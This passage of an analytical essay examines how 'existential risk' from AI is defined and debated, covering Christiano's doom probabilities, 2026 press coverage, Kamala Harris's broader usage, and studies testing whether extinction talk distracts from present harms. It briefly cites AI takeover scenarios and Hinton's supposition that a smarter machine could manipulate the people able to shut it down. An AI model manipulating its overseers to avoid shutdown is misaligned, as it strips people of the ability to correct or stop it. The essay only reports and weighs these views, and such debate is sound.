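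His answer more than quadruples from the first row to the last. The last row is the closest to existential catastrophe in the original sense. It adds the 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death from other causes such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other mistakes, including "creating a permanent dystopia". Half of the takeover probability comes from futures in which most people survive.

None of the rows gives a probability of extinction, because "most humans" does not mean all humans. The 9% first appears as the chance that most humans die for reasons other than a takeover, but *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* calls it "additional extinction probability" in the sum that produces 46%.

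Christiano gave looser figures in a podcast interview the same month, so reporters had less detail to work with. Fortune (2023) quoted him as putting the chance of "doom" shortly after human-level AI at up to 50-50, and the chance of a takeover in which many or most humans die at 10 to 20%. The first figure roughly matches his 46% and the second his 11%. The headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* used only the 50%. Readers who took "doom" to mean that everyone dies would have thought his estimate of that risk was several times higher than it was.

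### The words in 2026

In September 2026 such numbers reached a far larger audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI alignment team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Hubinger clearly meant literal extinction, since the post said that AI "could kill all humans".

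The coverage was less consistent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* used "extinction", "catastrophe" and "doom" side by side. As evidence that others shared Hubinger's position, it listed Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20% chance of human extinction and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which doesn't specify extinction.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), an explainer from the same week, is more careful than its headline. It defines "p(doom)", researchers' shorthand for their estimate of the danger, as the probability of "an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario", and says that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. This use of "existential" is broad and close to the original sense.

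Other recent uses of the term vary. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, from October 2025, introduced its question with Hinton's estimate of the risk of human extinction, which is the narrow sense. Three of the five experts it consulted answered no. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, asked about extinction or severe disempowerment, which is close to the original, broader sense. Bareis and colleagues associated the term mainly with AI escaping human control. These examples are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the broader meaning was still in use three years after the extinction statement.

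Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in the week of the Coxon controversy, still distinguished loss of control from mass death. Axios quoted him as saying he expected that, without more robust alignment, "we will permanently lose control" of superintelligence. If that happened, he added, "most people could die".

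## Kamala Harris's wider use and the "distraction" objection

While journalists treated "existential" and "extinction" as synonyms, some critics of the warnings gave "existential" a much wider meaning. An early example is an argument about the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. Google fired her in 2020 after she refused to withdraw a paper on AI's harms to marginalised people. On 2 May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that "these things are getting smarter than us" and that people should worry about how to keep control, according to Korn's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*. He also said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

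Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and another former Google employee, answered Hinton in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She found it "stunning" that anyone would say present harms "aren't existential", when Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers feel them most. She took his remark to mean "Those aren't existential to me."

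The words "to me" explain much of the disagreement. Whittaker was asking whose existence a harm threatens, while Hinton meant a threat to everyone's. Both were right, Hinton in the original sense of existential risk and Whittaker in the everyday sense. But people can easily hear "not as existentially serious" as "not as serious", which is a judgement about priorities.

Whittaker also doubted the danger itself. She saw no evidence that existing models had "the spark of consciousness", and said that people could still unplug the servers. Hinton's scenario doesn't require a conscious machine, so her first point doesn't answer it. They did disagree about unplugging the servers, since he thought a smarter machine could manipulate people, presumably including those able to shut it down.

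### Harris in London

Vice President Kamala Harris also applied the word "existential" to harms to individuals in a speech at the US Embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined Rishi Sunak's AI summit. She didn't mention Whittaker, and the idea is simple enough that she could have had it independently.

In the text published by the White House, Harris began with cyberattacks of unprecedented scale and AI-designed bioweapons "that could endanger the lives of millions". She said people often call these threats existential because "they could endanger the very existence of humanity". That explanation is close to the narrow, extinction-only sense, but her examples are much less severe. A weapon that killed ten million people would be a horrifying global catastrophe, but it would kill about one person in 800, and humanity would very probably recover. She did not mention an AI takeover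 or a permanent tyranny, so she was already using the term more loosely before she turned to harms to individuals.

She then turned to "additional threats" that are already causing harm and "which, to many people, also feel existential". "Additional" shows that she wasn't asking anyone to forget the large threats. "Feel" is a cautious word, but she dropped it in the four questions that followed, each of which asked whether something was "not existential":

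- A faulty algorithm removes an elderly man from his healthcare plan. Is that not existential "for him"?
- An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfakes. Is that not existential "for her"?
- Biased facial recognition puts a young father in prison. Is that not existential "for his family"?
- Disinformation leaves people unable to tell fact from fiction. Is that not existential "for democracy"?

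Each of Harris's questions describes a threat to something different. Losing healthcare can kill a person. A family can survive a father's imprisonment, but it will be changed, and a democracy can end while all its citizens live. Her last question, about democracy, comes closest to the original sense of "existential risk", because if disinformation destroyed democracy worldwide and permanently, the result could be an existential catastrophe.

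Harris used these cases to define AI safety, which she said must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as a whole and to individuals, communities, institutions and vulnerable populations. Many researchers had used "AI safety" mainly for accidents and catastrophes and had left bias to "AI ethics". Under her definition, bias in a healthcare algorithm is a safety matter. The definition had some practical importance because in the same speech she announced a US AI Safety Institute and described a planned programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals.

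Harris could have reached the same definition without the word "existential". A wrongful imprisonment belongs under safety because it is a serious harm that AI helped to cause. Calling it existential also claims that it is urgent, but makes the word less clear. If the word covers both a lost healthcare plan and the end of humanity, an official can't use it to decide which to deal with first, and Harris's definition doesn't rank them either.

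Harris called the large threats "profound" and never said that talking about them was a distraction. Other critics did.

### Does talk of extinction change what people worry about?

The distraction objection is older than the warnings of 2023. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, experts worried that stories about superintelligence might draw attention from pressing problems. One said that thought experiments about it are vivid and easy to talk about, but this doesn't mean "that's actually where the greatest risk lies".

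Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made the case in March 2023, when they objected to the pause letter, which had cited *Stochastic Parrots*, their paper on the dangers of large language models. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking AI-generated media, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Their best argument is probably that present harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", in the words of a summary of the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. If people blame a powerful digital mind, they may stop asking who chose to use a bad system and on whom.

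Mitchell, who used to help lead Google's AI ethics team, accused Hinton of "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography "to worry about something farther off", in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune. She told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

A later version of the objection slightly misquoted Bostrom's definition. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, about a paper by academic ethicists, describes "doomsayers" as fearing an outcome that would "permanently or drastically" curtail humanity's potential. Bostrom wrote "permanently and drastically" so that temporary setbacks would not count.

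Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction stories reduce concern about present harms in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, two in the United States and one split equally between the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

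Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing 69 hypotheses, which would otherwise make some false positives likely.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
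| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harms (1–5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who read about existential risks became somewhat more worried about them and, if anything, thought AI more capable of immediate harm. Only the −0.42 result supports the distraction objection. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and the larger June experiment, with 4,800 participants, did not reproduce it. Respondents in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

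In June, participants rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally, which is hard to understand if they were imagining everyone's death. Some may have been rating how much an outcome would affect their own lives, or may not have taken the extinction scenario literally.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. They don't test the effect of one story replacing another. An editor who runs an extinction story may have no room for one about a wrongful arrest, which readers may then never hear about. The experiments also don't show the effects of months of coverage or how legislators and donors respond. Hoes put the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussion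 of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

Warning of extinction may also be a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages at random and asked which was most and which was least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

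This method measures only how messages compare with each other, so last place doesn't mean that the extinction messages had no effect. Three messages are also a small sample for a whole theme, and one badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the entire mental health score. People's choices in a survey may not predict what they do. Jacob Coxon's warning reached a huge audience eleven months later, although viewing a post isn't the same as acting on it.

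Trippenbach and colleagues are themselves worried about extinction. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children partly because the resulting rules, such as independent audits and testing before release, could also reduce catastrophic risks. If they are right, it is hard to sustain the fear that extinction will monopolise public concern, because it does so badly against other themes.

### Does it divert money and policy?

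Governments and donors could change their priorities even if public concern stayed the same. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a careful case for this worry in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the day the extinction statement appeared. They wrote that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They thought most signatories expected runaway AI to require a scientific advance nobody could yet foresee, whereas AI was already causing harm that governments could reduce immediately. They also asked why anyone would trust us to handle future AI "if we won't do the hard work" of dealing with the problems we already have.

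Some legislators shared the concern. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. However, the Lords committee did not rule out catastrophic risks.

The most detailed check for such a diversion is an online analysis from late 2023, written for readers in the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common. Its author works in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the existential-risk side of the debate. The evidence on policy is mixed. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. But three of the four discussions of risks at the UK summit concerned subjects related to existential risk, which the author accepted as some evidence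 that it was crowding out other concerns. The organisers had said they thought other bodies were better suited to dealing with bias and misinformation.

Funders continued to support work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. In her London speech, Harris announced that ten philanthropies had committed an initial $200 million to work that included protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

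The analysis also used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by 0.2 standard deviations, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3, which the author called the one possible case of distraction. But searches for "AI ethics" also fell, by 0.1, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to −0.02. This effect is small, but by the author's own standard it should have counted as a second possible case.

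This evidence is inconclusive, and the author called each piece of it weak. The main difficulty is that ChatGPT increased interest in nearly everything to do with AI. Grants for work on bias could therefore have risen in 2023, but by less than they would have without the extinction warnings. The search model is meant to control for general interest in AI, but it assumes that no other hidden cause affects both kinds of search, an assumption the author conceded is false.

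*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) presents the objection as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that discussing existential risk increases hype and investment, gives technology executives more influence, frames public debate around the future, and leads to legislation aimed at future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues found little support for either. They argued that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom and that politicians continued to deal with present harms. For example, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

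They accepted that some trade-offs exist. Removing biased or toxic material from training data, for instance, might greatly reduce present harms but do little about a rogue superintelligence. Their case is also less independent than it looks, because it relies on the same online analysis and one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They argue persuasively that critics have not demonstrated a large diversion, but they do not show that there was none.

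Even a real diversion of attention might be justified. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold. He suggests that with eight billion lives at stake, the acceptable risk should be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about one in ten million. This is a good reason to investigate extinction risk, but it doesn't establish how much to spend on it. Price wants attention to both kinds of risk.

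Governments turned their attention away from existential risk at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, which approved of the change for the time being because resources were limited. A study of whether present harms gained money or attention as a result would test the objection better than most of the evidence from 2023.

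### Does it help AI companies?

The accusation that extinction talk serves the industry is partly about motives. In a tweet quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, Bender wrote that when "the AI bros scream 'Look a monster!'", they are distracting people from data theft, wasted energy and biased systems. A June 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, made a more general case. In a passage quoted by Price, it said that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors also thought this image let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

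Lazar and colleagues suspected that the companies wanted regulation that would "further cement their power". They were wary of people who hope both to profit from bringing fire and to "be trusted as the firefighters". Their suspicion is more plausible than the claim that extinction talk weakens the case for regulation. A company that tells a government its product might kill everyone is inviting rules, and an established company can afford to comply more easily than a new competitor can.

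Swoboda and colleagues reply that scaring the public would be a risky strategy, and that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. They also note that many signatories of the extinction statement were academics and others who didn't share the executives' financial interests. The industry was also divided. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, told the Associated Press that talk of an "extinction-level event" harmed "real pragmatic policy efforts". Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, made a similar complaint. If companies do benefit from talk of extinction, some of their leaders either didn't think so or had more to gain from dismissing it.

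Nobody seems to have measured how much the warnings helped or hurt these companies. A self-interested warning can be true, so motives are weak evidence about how likely extinction is.

### Present harms as a path to catastrophe

Most of this argument assumes that present harms and existential risks are separate and compete for attention. Brauner and Chan questioned this in an August 2023 TIME article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, arguing that work on present problems could help prevent extinction. Kasirzadeh (2024) went further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* and suggested that present harms could build up into an existential catastrophe.

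In the usual picture, which she calls "decisive", a superintelligence takes over or wipes people out in one abrupt event. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it never recovers. She keeps Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe but not his view that it must be a single decisive event.

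Her illustration is set in 2035. Deepfakes have made it almost impossible to tell what is real, and governments use AI to watch their citizens, who begin to censor themselves. Trust in the media and public institutions falls. Automated trading and deceptive financial products destabilise the economy, while criminals hijack poorly secured household devices to attack infrastructure. Each problem makes the others worse. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and the weakened system fails.

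Present harms matter here for a different reason from the one Harris gave. The table applies Kasirzadeh's account to Harris's four examples.

| Harris's example | Existential for whom, according to Harris | Possible contribution to a collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost healthcare plan | The patient | Many such errors could destroy trust in institutions |
| Deepfake abuse | The woman threatened | Little directly, but the same tools can manipulate voters |
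| Wrongful imprisonment | The man's family | Biased policing and surveillance could silence dissent |
| Disinformation | Democracy | A divided public may be unable to respond to a crisis |

Harris counts a single wrongful imprisonment as existential, but under Kasirzadeh's account it bears on existential risk only if it belongs to a pattern that makes society more fragile. Kasirzadeh's approach keeps the term precise, though Whittaker could fairly object that an innocent man in prison deserves help whether or not his case brings civilisation closer to collapse.

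The hypothesis is weakest in its claim that the collapse would be "unrecoverable". Bostrom expected people to rebuild even after a global nuclear war, so it is unclear why they could not recover from blackouts on three continents, even if they barely trusted each other. Kasirzadeh also sets aside where the critical thresholds lie, and without knowing that, nobody can say how much a given reduction in bias or disinformation lowers the risk of collapse.

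Kasirzadeh's argument also depends on keeping the original sense of "existential risk". Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers use the term more broadly, but propose that it should primarily mean human extinction because most current discussion is about extinction. Under that definition, a permanent worldwide collapse with survivors would no longer count, and most of the connection Kasirzadeh draws between present harms and existential risk would disappear.
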